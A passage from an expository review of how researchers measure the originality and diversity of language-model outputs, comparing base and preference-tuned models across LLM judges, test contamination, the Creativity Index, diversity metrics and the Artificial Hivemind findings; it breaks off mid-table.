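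Labelling texts as AI-written should matter less when researchers compare base and tuned models, because the label would be true of both. But judges may guess that a text is AI-written even without a label, and a tuned model's style may be easier to recognise. Someone who dislikes AI writing could then mark down the tuned model's poems and not the base model's. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which used a similar contest between writers and models, set out to test whether the detectability of AI text is related to people's judgments of its quality. A study of tuning could ask judges to guess the author after they finish rating, then check whether the guesses predict the ratings.

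### Can language models replace the judges?

Many researchers use language models as judges instead of people, but the results vary widely. In the *Art or Artifice?* experiment, three models applied the 14 tests to the same stories, and their verdicts barely correlated with the experts'.

Sawicki and colleagues had more success when they asked Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o to rate and rank, in sets of 15, the 90 poems from magazines and the beginners' forum. Claude's quality ratings correlated with the prestige of the source at up to .87, compared with −.33 for Lamb's lay judges, but the correlation fell to .57 when Claude assessed all 90 poems at once. The models may have seen some of the published poems in training, which would make the task easier. Recognising what a prestigious magazine would publish is also different from recognising originality. When asked how unlike other poems each one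 was, the models gave ratings that correlated with prestige at between .63 and .75.

Language models may also agree with each other for reasons unrelated to human judgment. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues (2024) had four models write 300 uses for everyday objects and then assess them all. The models' assessments correlated with each other above .7 on average, and the models didn't favour their own answers. Their assessments also correlated above .77 with the order the researchers treated as correct. The researchers based that order on the prompts, which had asked for common, creative or highly creative uses, and not on human ratings. The result shows that models can distinguish these three kinds of answer, which is easier than telling which of two creative answers is more original.

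Agreement between runs of a single model is even weaker evidence. Sawicki and colleagues simulated different judges by sampling the same model repeatedly at temperature 1. If a model mistakes unusual vocabulary for originality, it will probably repeat the mistake across a hundred runs, and the reliability formula will show excellent agreement.

Direct comparisons with human ratings of originality give more modest results. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts, the ratings of seven model judges correlated with human ratings at about .40 on average. The correlation was almost the same for texts written by people and by models.

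Researchers can train a model to match human judgments more closely, but they have to choose the right judgments. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of Reddit stories for which readers' preferences were known. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained on such pairs, picked the preferred story 73% of the time, and trained judges reached 78%. A judge trained this way could be misleading in a study of preference tuning. If readers like pleasant poems more than original ones, the judge would score the loss of originality that researchers are trying to detect as an improvement.

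A model judge can also be right about many individual texts and wrong about the difference between two conditions. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared stories models wrote when given all their instructions at once with stories they wrote when given the instructions in stages. The automatic scores correlated positively with human ratings on all five qualities measured, including originality. But on average the judge rated the stories from staged instructions as slightly more original, by 0.08 points, while people rated them as less original, by 0.19 points.

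The human difference has a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.38, so there may be no real disagreement. But a study of tuning also compares the averages of two conditions, and the difference between them may be just as small. Before relying on a model judge, researchers would need to have people rate a sample of answers from the base and tuned models, and check that the automatic scores show a similar difference.

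## Are the answers new or recalled from training text?

A judge who finds an answer original usually can't tell whether the model composed it or copied it from its training text. Copying is a particular risk with creativity tests because psychologists have published them, with example answers, for more than half a century.

### How the tests get into training data

Much of a model's training text comes from the web, which includes journal articles, test manuals and scoring guides. Researchers also tend to reuse the same test items. Haase and colleagues took their sixteen AUT objects from earlier publications, the oldest from 1960. Their prompt also explains what counts as a creative idea in the same 24-word sentence that Stevenson and colleagues included in their GPT-3 prompt three years earlier.

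Answers are public too. Stevenson and colleagues posted online their students' uses for a book, a fork and a tin can, with English translations and the rating rules. A model trained on such a page could learn the question and the kind of answer that earns a high score.

There is little direct evidence that models repeat this material. Stevenson and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the RAT and several insight problems (puzzles with unexpected solutions). The answers seemed to come word for word from journal articles or manuals, so the researchers thought it likely that GPT-3's training data contained many creativity tests. But they don't print the answers or name the articles, and their remark isn't about the AUT, where GPT-3 scored lower than the students on originality.

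Later papers state the point more firmly but add no evidence. Qiu and Hu cite the same remark as showing that GPT-3 could directly replicate content from journals and manuals. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) write that standard test items often appear in pretraining data, but they didn't search any training data. They also report that GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini do very well on the RAT, AUT and DAT, which could be due to memory or ability.

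Recall would affect the three tests differently. A model that remembered a RAT answer would get that item right. On the AUT, remembering a common use, such as a brick as a doorstop, would lower a model's originality score, while remembering a use that raters admired would raise it. The DAT gives everyone the same instructions, so one memorised list would be enough for a high score.

### When a leak biases the comparison

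A base model and its tuned version share the same pretraining, so test material that leaked into the pretraining text doesn't by itself favour either one. It creates a false difference in measured originality only if one model reproduces more of it than the other.

Suppose a version of the RAT has 100 items, and the pretraining text contains the answers to 40 of them. The table shows two invented cases. In the first, tuning makes the model better at recalling leaked answers but no better at solving items. In the second, tuning makes the model worse at solving items and leaves its recall unchanged.

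| Case | Model | Answers recalled | Share of other items solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better recall | Base | 10 | 50% | 55 |
| | Tuned | 30 | 50% | 65 |
| Lower ability | Base | 20 | 50% | 60 |
| | Tuned | 20 | 40% | 52 |

In the first case, the tuned model seems to have gained ability but has only remembered more. In the second, both models get the recalled items right, so the score falls by 8 points when the true loss is 10. A leak can therefore hide part of a loss even when both models recall equally well.

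Tuning might increase recall of training text. A tuned model strays from the question less often, so it has more chances to reproduce a published answer. If it reproduced the same answer on every run, its variety across samples would also fall. But tuning could reduce recall if developers train the model not to reproduce copyrighted text. All of this is inference. Stevenson and colleagues tested only GPT-3 and Wadhwa and colleagues tested no base models, so neither study shows whether tuning changes recall.

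A leak can also bias the comparison through the tuning data. If that data contains test items, the tuned model has trained on material that the base model may not have. Researchers can check for this directly when developers publish the data.

### Searching the tuning data

Karouzos and colleagues searched four of the datasets used to tune Olmo 3 for text from the 15 benchmarks in their study of diversity. For each benchmark item, they listed every 13-gram (a sequence of 13 consecutive words or punctuation marks), searched for each one in the tuning data, and calculated the share of the item that the matches covered. They then averaged the shares over all items in the benchmark.

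Nine benchmarks overlapped by at most 2% with any of the datasets. The other six overlapped by 7% to 30% with at least one. Two of the datasets belong to the Think models, which reason before they answer, and two to the Instruct models, which answer directly.

| Benchmark | Think SFT | Think DPO | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 21.5% | 14.7% | 30.1% | 20.9% |
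| WildBench (user requests) | 20.5% | 6.5% | 26.4% | 6.9% |
| MATH-Geometry | 15.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| CRUXEval (code) | 9.5% | 5.5% | 11.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH-Algebra | 10.2% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 7.6% | 6.8% | 7.3% | 7.2% |

Tuning data can contain benchmark text, and here the SFT data contained more of it than the preference data did. Some of this text came indirectly, through mathematics questions from a collection that other researchers had derived from a second collection, which drew on the MATH training set.

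The overlap doesn't seem to explain why Olmo 3's answers became more alike. We can measure variety by the semantic distance between answers to the same prompt. By this measure, the final Think model kept an average of 32% of the base model's variety on the nine benchmarks with little overlap and 47% on the six with high overlap. The final Instruct model kept 33% and 36%. If leaked items were the main cause, variety should have fallen more on the benchmarks with high overlap. It fell less, although the two groups also contain different kinds of task.

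None of the 15 benchmarks is a creativity test. The closest is WritingPrompts, which asks for stories and had no measurable overlap with any of the four datasets. Karouzos and colleagues didn't search the pretraining data, where published creativity tests are more likely to appear.

Their method of searching for 13-word sequences would also work badly on creativity tests. An RAT item has only three words, and "What are some creative uses for a fork?" has eight, so both are too short. The 24-word sentence in the two AUT prompts is long enough, but it would match any page that quotes the instructions, even if the page names a different object or gives no answers. The search would also miss paraphrases and translations. To check for leaked AUT answers, researchers would have to search for the object together with distinctive uses.

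### Asking new questions

A simpler remedy is to replace the familiar brick with an object that researchers haven't used before. The model then can't repeat published answers about that object, but it can still adapt answers about similar ones. Researchers also need new human answers for comparison, and once they publish those answers, the object is no longer new. The remedy doesn't work for the DAT, which has no object to replace.

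For their association test, Qiu and Hu chose 110 starting words from a dictionary project that covers 22 areas of meaning, taking five words of varying frequency from each area. They say this minimises the risk of contamination. The claim is reasonable because an association chain has no answer key to memorise, but they didn't test it.

Wadhwa and colleagues created CREATE, a set of 931 questions about links between real people, genes, drugs and other entities. They built the questions automatically from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, Wikidata lists Robbie Vinton and Vincent Gallo as cast members of *Goodfellas*, and Gallo as a painter. A language model used these facts to write a question asking for different ways to connect Vinton with a painter. The film guarantees at least one connection, but a model being tested earns credit for any true connection.

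The score for a set of connections is

s = Σᵢ γ^(i−1) f(uᵢ) minⱼ d(uᵢ, uⱼ),

where f is the quality of connection uᵢ, d is its rescaled semantic distance from each connection counted before it, and γ is a discount for longer lists. The first connection has a distance of 1. The scoring program orders the connections by repeatedly picking the one that adds the most.

A false connection has a quality of 0, and a true one has a quality from 1 to 5, depending on its weakest link. A link that at most ten people or things could share scores 5, while one that 5,000 or more could share, such as having studied at a large university, scores 1. Suppose a model finds two unrelated connections with qualities of 4 and 3, plus a near copy of the first at a distance of 0.1. With γ at 0.9, the score is 4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 4 × 0.1, or about 7.0, of which the near copy adds about 0.3.

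CREATE makes it hard to recall a finished answer, because a model is unlikely to have memorised a list of ways to link Robbie Vinton with painters. But the model still has to recall the facts, and many of those are in its training text. So a difference between two models could reflect which facts they can recall as much as how well they combine them.

Caution also affects the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly, partly because it hesitated to give answers that might be false. Tuning can change how cautious a model is, and base models might not follow the test's strict output format, so a comparison of base and tuned models would need to control for caution and formatting.

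The automatic fact-checker may penalise unusual answers too. One of the researchers checked 346 links by hand and found that the fact-checker had wrongly rejected 23% of the true ones. It most often made mistakes about obscure people and things, which are likely to appear in the least familiar connections.

### Overlap as a measure of originality

Researchers can use overlap with existing text to measure originality, rather than treating it as a flaw in a test. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text someone could assemble from phrases already on the web.

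A word in a text counts as unique if no phrase of at least L words that contains it appears in a reference collection. The share of unique words is the text's L-uniqueness. Researchers calculate this for a range of values of L and add up the results.

Suppose the only phrases of five or more words that the collection shares with the sentence "They heated a brick and left it under the blankets" are "They heated a brick and", "and left it under the blankets", and parts of the second phrase.

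| Minimum length | Words that are part of a match | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | all ten | 0 |
| 6 | the last six | 0.4 |
| 7 | none | 1.0 |

Over these three lengths, the index is 1.4. A sentence with no matches would score 3.

Lu and colleagues searched for matches in a collection of 900 million web documents. Their search program finds the longest match starting at each word and reuses that result for the next word, so it needs at most two lookups per word. It can also count near matches, phrases that use different words but have similar meanings.

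One study measured the effect of RLHF by having base and tuned versions of GPT, LLaMA 2 and OLMo continue novels from an opening sentence. When only exact matches with existing text counted, the tuned versions' originality index was 30.1% lower on average. This is a large difference. It means the base models scored about 43% higher than the tuned ones, a wider gap than the 35.4% between *The Hunger Games* and the lower-scoring *Twilight*. When near matches also counted, the drop was only 8.9%.

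Lu and colleagues suggest that the models learned a style people prefer, which made their wording less varied. Another of their results supports this: counting near matches widened the gap between human novelists and tuned models from 52.2% to 102.5%, so counting them doesn't shrink every difference. The tuned models seem to have adopted more common phrasing, while the originality of their content changed much less. However, these models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the drop measures the combined effect of that and preference tuning.

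The index also depends on what the reference collection leaves out. If a tuned model copies a phrase from private tuning data, the phrase will probably count as new, which would understate the drop in originality. GPT-4 had trained on text newer than the collection, so Lu and colleagues compared its writing with text generated by three other models. That comparison measures how much GPT-4 resembles other models, not whether it repeats text from the web.

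A match also doesn't prove that a model memorised a particular document, since many documents may contain the same phrase. Like the DAT, the index doesn't detect repetition across runs.

### New phrases that aren't creative

The main objection to the Creativity Index is that a new sequence of words may not be a good one. *Death of the Novel(ty)* tested this with 26 professional writers, who judged phrases in passages from *The New Yorker* and from language models. A phrase counted as creative if a writer found that it made sense alone, fitted its context and was novel. A GPT-5 phrase about "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was statistically unusual but didn't fit its context.

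The writers were more likely to find a phrase creative if it had higher n-gram novelty, and the odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation. They still found only about 9% of the phrases with the highest n-gram novelty creative. This is weaker evidence against the measure than it may seem, because they found only about 7% of all the phrases novel. The measure also misses some creative phrases. About a quarter of those the writers identified had below-average n-gram novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary words in an ordinary order.

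The study also compared the Creativity Index with novelty scores from GPT-5, using 450 choices that experts made between pairs of passages. Each measure alone predicted the experts' choices. Adding the index to GPT-5's scores didn't significantly improve the prediction (p = .35), and adding GPT-5's scores to the index improved it only marginally (p = .096), so the two measures overlap a good deal.

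*Death of the Novel(ty)* found that the more novel a phrase from the two open models, OLMo and OLMo 2, was, the less likely it was to fit the context. Human writing showed no such pattern. If tuning removes phrases that don't fit, it will lower the Creativity Index while making the writing better. Some of the 30.1% drop could be an improvement of this kind, but the paper didn't compare base models with tuned ones, so it can't show how much. Measures that combine novelty with quality, like the one in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, are meant to separate such improvements from a loss of originality.

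## What do diversity metrics measure and what do they miss?

Diversity metrics can detect a model that repeats itself across runs, which the Creativity Index cannot. A researcher runs one prompt many times and calculates how much the answers differ. But each metric defines difference differently, so a tuned model can look more varied than its base model on one metric and far less varied on another.

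### Different words

The simplest metric, distinct-n, counts the distinct n-grams in a set of answers and divides by the total number of n-grams. Suppose a model gives two answers, "hold a door open" and "hold a gate open". Five of the eight words are distinct, so distinct-1 is 5/8, or 0.63. Five of the six two-word sequences are distinct, so distinct-2 is 5/6, or 0.83.

Longer answers get lower scores because all text keeps reusing words such as "the" and "of". *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) showed that distinct-n falls roughly in a straight line as responses get longer. It proposed a corrected version, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD):

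EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T)),

where U is the number of different n-grams, T is the total number and V is the size of the vocabulary. The bottom of the fraction is the number of different items to expect from T random draws if all V items are equally likely. Karouzos and colleagues average the score over n-grams of one to five words.

The correction can be very small. The stories in the Karouzos study averaged about 700 words, so 16 of them contain about 11,000 words. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the formula gives an expected count of about 10,400 different words. Dividing by 10,400 instead of 11,000 raises the score by only 6%, far too little to offset the repetition in ordinary English. The original test pooled 2,000 responses at a time, which makes the correction larger.

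### Different meanings

Distinct-n treats "prop a door open" and "stop a door closing" as mostly different. To measure meaning instead, researchers embed the K answers to a prompt and average the semantic distance over every pair:

D = (2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σᵢ<ⱼ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)),

where eᵢ is the embedding of answer i.

The Vendi Score starts from the same similarities but converts them into an effective number of different answers. The researcher makes a K-by-K table of the cosine similarities, divides every entry by K, and finds the table's eigenvalues, which show how the answers are spread over independent directions. The eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1, and the score is

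Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

It is 1 if all the answers are identical and K if they are all unrelated.

If a model gives four answers in two identical pairs, and the pairs are unrelated to each other, four of the six pairwise distances are 1 and the other two are 0, so the average is 0.67. Replacing one pair with two strings of nonsense, unrelated to each other and to the remaining answers, raises the average to 0.83.

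| Four answers | Mean distance | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| doorstop, doorstop, pigment, pigment | 0.67 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| doorstop, doorstop, nonsense, other nonsense | 0.83 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 2.83 |

Both scores rise even though the model now produces only one of its two original ideas. A base model that often strays from the task could score higher in the same way.

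The Vendi Score can distinguish between sets of outputs that have nearly the same mean distance. If 16 answers fall into two unrelated groups of eight identical answers, their mean distance is 0.53 and their Vendi Score is 2. The base model's stories in the Karouzos study had a mean distance of 0.54 but a Vendi Score of 6.9, which reflects a much wider range. However, the two metrics use the same embeddings, so when they agree, one does not independently confirm the other.

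### Different claims

A third approach measures whether answers contradict each other. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of answers, the researcher subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and averages the result over both orders of the pair. The diversity score is one minus the average over all pairs. It is near 0 if the answers imply each other, near 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if they tend to contradict each other.

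This makes sense for questions on which people hold opposing views, but it is less useful for creative tasks. Using a brick as a doorstop neither implies nor contradicts grinding it into pigment, and two stories with the same plot can contradict each other because the hero is 30 in one and 40 in the other. NLI models also learn from single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compared the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. An extra opening sentence in one answer would misalign the sentences that follow.

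### Answers that are worth seeing twice

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with identical plots but different character names count as the same. The researchers wrote 100 of the benchmark's 1,100 prompts and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Some prompts ask for creative work, such as a riddle, but others ask for the roll of an imaginary die or the name of an African capital.

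The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier. To score a model, they sample ten answers to each prompt and use the classifier to compare each new answer with one from each existing group. If none match, the answer starts a new group. The number of groups is the model's distinct score.

A second score, utility, takes quality into account:

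utility = ((1 − p) / (1 − p^k)) × Σᵢ p^(i−1) nᵢ uᵢ,

where k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The value p, set at 0.8, is the assumed chance that a user asks for another answer. Ten different pieces of nonsense, each rated 1, have a distinct score of 10 but a utility of 1. Two good answers rated 8, followed by eight repeats, have a distinct score of 2 and a utility of 3.2.

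The two scores rank real models differently too.

| Tuned model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model gave twice as many different answers as the largest but had lower utility, so many of its extra answers were probably poor.

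Utility avoids rewarding nonsense, but it may favor preference-tuned models. Its quality ratings come from a reward model, and preference tuning trains models to score well on this kind of rating, so a tuned model could gain utility from its style alone.

### When the metrics disagree

Karouzos and colleagues applied four metrics to stories generated by Olmo 3, with 16 per prompt. The table compares the base model with the two models that completed all three tuning stages.

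| Metric | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD (words and phrases) | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Mean semantic distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Vendi Score (maximum 16) | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| NLI diversity | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

After tuning, the stories' EAD more than tripled but their semantic distance fell by nearly two-thirds, so whether tuning appears to increase or reduce variety depends on which metric a researcher uses. NLI diversity hardly changed in the Think model.

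Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety in content but not in wording. The fall in semantic distance fits this interpretation, but the rise in EAD could have another cause. EAD pools the phrases from all 16 stories, so it also falls when a single story repeats itself. Base models sometimes get stuck repeating a sentence, and the researchers allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. A few looping stories could give the base model a very low score even if no two of its stories were alike.

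Temperature doesn't explain the reversal. The base model's EAD on stories was 0.36 at its recommended settings, which include a higher temperature, and that is still less than half the tuned models' scores. But temperature affects some metrics more than others. Moving from the recommended settings to the study's settings reduced the base model's EAD by an average of 18% over all 15 tasks, its semantic distance by 11% and its NLI diversity by 3%.

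Even metrics based on meaning can rise without a clear increase in the number of ideas. In an experiment in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 15 models wrote metaphors about 12 topics. Telling them to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised the number of dimensions over which their pooled embeddings spread from 13.8 to 44.8. When a language model sorted the metaphors by core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. This count is uncertain because the most effective prompt rewordings also produced many more metaphors that the labelling model couldn't classify.

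### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known measurement of repetition uses semantic similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 100 open-ended requests from real ChatGPT conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times at temperature 1.0.

Repetition within a model was measured by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of its answers to the same request. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Repetition between models was measured by comparing different models' answers to the same request, and the average similarity for each pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

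They also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked the 50 most similar to each other. On average, those 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinctive answer.

Like the similarity scores on the AUT, these numbers need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between random answers to different requests, but they say this only illustrates the scale and is not a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

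*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reanalysed answers from 43 of the models, looking for pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model identified the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did. The lowest similarities between models in the original study are therefore about what two answers with different ideas would typically score.

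Some repetition remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answers to the same request were about two to three times as likely to be very similar as answers with different ideas. The correction may also be too strong, because models wrote the pairs with different ideas, and any style the models share within a topic raises the baseline.

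The count of eight models also needs a baseline. If all 25 models gave interchangeable answers, 50 answers chosen at random would come from about 22 of them. Eight is closer to complete separation between models than to complete mixing, though nobody knows what the count would be for 25 different people.

Average similarity also gives little information about rare answers, which matter most for originality. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of metaphors for time in a two-dimensional plot, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. The reanalysis labelled the metaphors directly. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river, but others compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Fifty slightly different versions of one metaphor could have the same average similarity as a set with one dominant metaphor and several rare ones.

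Jiang and colleagues leave open whether pretraining, tuning or something else causes the repetition. Comparing different companies' models won't identify the cause, partly because more capable models tend to be more repetitive. Schapiro and colleagues found that variety on the Hivemind requests correlated at −.59 with scores on MMLU-Pro, the general exam. A researcher who compared a small base model with a large tuned one could mistake an effect of capability for an effect of tuning.

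### Length, format and the number of runs

Length can distort comparisons because many metrics give shorter texts higher diversity scores. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) found that this bias can also affect training. They had models write five-sentence stories and paired them for preference tuning, with the more diverse story in each pair preferred. When an existing selection method ignored length, the preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, so a model tuned on these pairs might learn to write shorter stories instead of more varied ones. Requiring the two stories to be within five words of each other reduced the average difference to about one word.

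Karouzos and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain their results, because tasks with similar answer lengths had very different levels of variety. For example, answers to school mathematics problems and to questions about common misconceptions both averaged about 140 words, but their mean semantic distances were 0.13 and 0.26. This check compares tasks using lengths averaged over all 13 models, so it doesn't show whether the base model's answers to a given prompt were longer or shorter than the tuned models'. A direct check would compare answers of equal length from the base and tuned models.

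The format of answers can affect diversity scores even more. In the new set of metaphors for time, 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors, and most of these lists came from five models. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 with the lists included and 1.9 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor. If tuning teaches a model to offer several options, a metric that counts every option will show a gain in variety even if the model produces the same list on each run.

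The choice of embedding had less effect here. The main results of the reanalysis held with embedding models from both OpenAI and Google. But a threshold such as 0.8 only has meaning for the embedding researchers chose it for, so they can't reuse it in a study with a different embedding.

The number of runs affects some metrics and not others. Suppose one model chooses at random from 10 unrelated answers and another from 100.

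| Answers available | Different answers in 10 runs | Different answers in 100 runs | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 63 | 0.99 |

The second model has ten times as many answers, but with 10 runs it seems only about one and a half times as varied. With more runs, the count shows more of the difference, but the expected mean distance doesn't change and is already near its maximum for both models. The Vendi Score has the same limitation as the count, because it can't exceed the number of runs. Scores based on 10 runs, as in NoveltyBench, therefore aren't directly comparable with scores based on 16, as in the Karouzos study.

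### Do the scores match human judgments of diversity?

Tevet and Berant compared automatic metrics with human judgments in 2021. As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* recounts, metrics based on n-grams mostly captured the form of the answers. Cosine distance between sentence embeddings was the best automatic measure of variety in content, but it did worse than human raters. All the metrics based on neural networks did even worse on a set of answers built so that differences in form gave no clue to differences in content, which means that part of their apparent sensitivity to meaning came from wording.

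That test is older than current chatbots and embedding models. In a newer comparison for NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues found that three standard measures of text overlap and similarity diverged from human judgments, so they trained a classifier. It agreed with the human labels on 79 of 100 new pairs. The researchers wrote the labels themselves, so the figure measures how well the classifier learned their definition of a useful difference, and other people might define it differently.

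Errors on single pairs can add up when the classifier sorts ten answers. Suppose it got each comparison wrong 21% of the time, independently of the others. Ten equivalent answers would then form about 2.1 groups on average, and ten different answers would form only about 5.4. Real errors can't follow this pattern exactly, because the models' scores range from 1.76 to 6.74, which is wider than the range between those averages, and a classifier is unlikely to separate identical texts. But wrongly separating equivalent answers and wrongly grouping different ones both push scores towards the middle, which would make a loss of variety after tuning look smaller than it is.

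No one seems to have tested the current metrics against human judgments of diversity on large sets of answers from base and tuned models. Answers from the two kinds of model differ in length, format and coherence as well as in ideas, so a metric could match people's judgments of chatbot answers but not their judgments of a base model's rambling answers.

### Adding a human reference set

None of these metrics measures how original a model's answers are compared with people's, because they compare the answers only with each other. If the embeddings of all the answers rotated together to a region of the embedding space with different meanings, the distances between them would stay the same, and so would the Vendi Score.

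To measure originality, researchers need to compare a model's outputs with human answers to the same prompt, as some studies of the AUT do. NoveltyBench includes eight human answers to each of its 100 handwritten prompts, all written by the researchers, who work or study at the same university. Zhang and colleagues used these answers as a cautious estimate of human variety and found that even this group gave more varied answers than most of the models. However, eight answers are too few to identify rare ideas, because an idea that one person in 20 would suggest has a 66% chance of not appearing among them.

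The metaphors for time show why the reference set matters. Comparing time to a river is one of the oldest metaphors people have, so a model that chooses it in 80% of its answers might be unusually repetitive or might be copying human habits. To find out, the reanalysis researchers ran a small pilot in which they collected metaphors from people online. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use the submissions as a baseline.

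## How do tuned models compare with their base models?

Most studies that compare tuned models with their base models find less variety after tuning. But a base model only continues text, so researchers have to adapt the task for it, and each adaptation can create or hide a difference between the models.

### Getting a base model to do the task

The usual solution is to write the task as the start of a document, as Schapiro and colleagues did when they gave the DAT to base models. West and Potts found that their base models often needed context where the tuned models got a direct command. Base and tuned models then receive different prompts, so some of the difference in their answers could come from the wording.

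In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. They tested five pairs of base and tuned models on 53 story ideas from a Reddit writing forum. The base models received the idea, the words "The story is as follows:" and the first 20 tokens of a human-written story. Without such openings, base models often repeated themselves or wrote something other than a story. The tuned models wrote from this same text in one condition and from an instruction in their chat template, the fixed formatting that separates a user's words from the model's, in another. Each model wrote 50 stories per idea in each condition.

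The tuned models' stories were less varied than the base models' on every metric applied to a single idea. The chat template usually reduced variety further, so the gap came partly from training and partly from the format.

The fifty different openings make the stories differ before the model writes anything, which may make the gap between models look smaller. They also give the model a person's idea to build on, so the story's originality isn't entirely the model's own.

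*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) shows the effect of the chat template alone. It repeated the metaphor experiment from *Artificial Hivemind* on the same 14 models with and without chat templates, and the metaphors were much more varied without them. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot, not a count of ideas. A study that uses the template only for tuned models will count the template's effect as an effect of training. That may still be the right comparison for measuring what chatbot users get, since chatbots always use the template.

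Another option is to show the base model a few finished examples. These can steer its answers, as with the AUT. Peeperkorn and colleagues avoided them because they also add their own variation.

Researchers also discard unusable answers. This matters little when few answers are unusable, as in West and Potts's test of random numbers, but Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) dropped their only base model from *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* because so many of its answers were invalid.

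Even valid answers may not be comparable one for one, because some may contain more information than others. Lake, Choi and Durrett report in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that tuned models give longer answers that combine information a base model spreads over several. For example, five base-model answers that each recommend a different museum will look more varied than five tuned answers that each list all five museums, although every user of the tuned model hears about all five.

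### Matching the temperature

Testing both models at temperature 1 shows how tuning changed the output probabilities, but not whether a user could restore the lost variety by raising the tuned model's temperature.

West and Potts asked 8-billion-parameter models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. For each tuned model, they tried temperatures from 1 to 3 and picked the lowest at which its next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the added randomness produced outputs that weren't valid numbers.

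Suppose, for example, that a tuned model gives 7 a probability of about 0.9, each of the other ten numbers about 0.01, and each of 100,000 irrelevant tokens one in a billion. At temperature 1, almost all of its outputs are valid numbers. At temperature 2, about 62% of its outputs are invalid, and 7 still makes up nearly half of the valid ones.

### Which base models are public

These comparisons are possible only when a developer publishes both versions of a model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) used seven pairs of models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Peeperkorn and colleagues also used Gemma 2, OLMo and OLMo 2. Olmo 3's base model is public too.

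The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini offer the public only tuned versions of their current models. Evidence on base models therefore comes from smaller, mostly older systems. Nobody outside those companies can check whether tuning has the same effect on the models most people use.

### Early comparisons

OpenAI used to offer a base model, which made one of the first comparisons possible. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model davinci, and one with text-davinci-003, which was tuned on human feedback. When a writer asked for help, the model offered five ways to continue the text.

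This task is fair to a base model because the model only has to continue text, and the writers could reject irrelevant suggestions. They accepted suggestions from the two models at almost the same rate.

| | Alone | With davinci (base) | With text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
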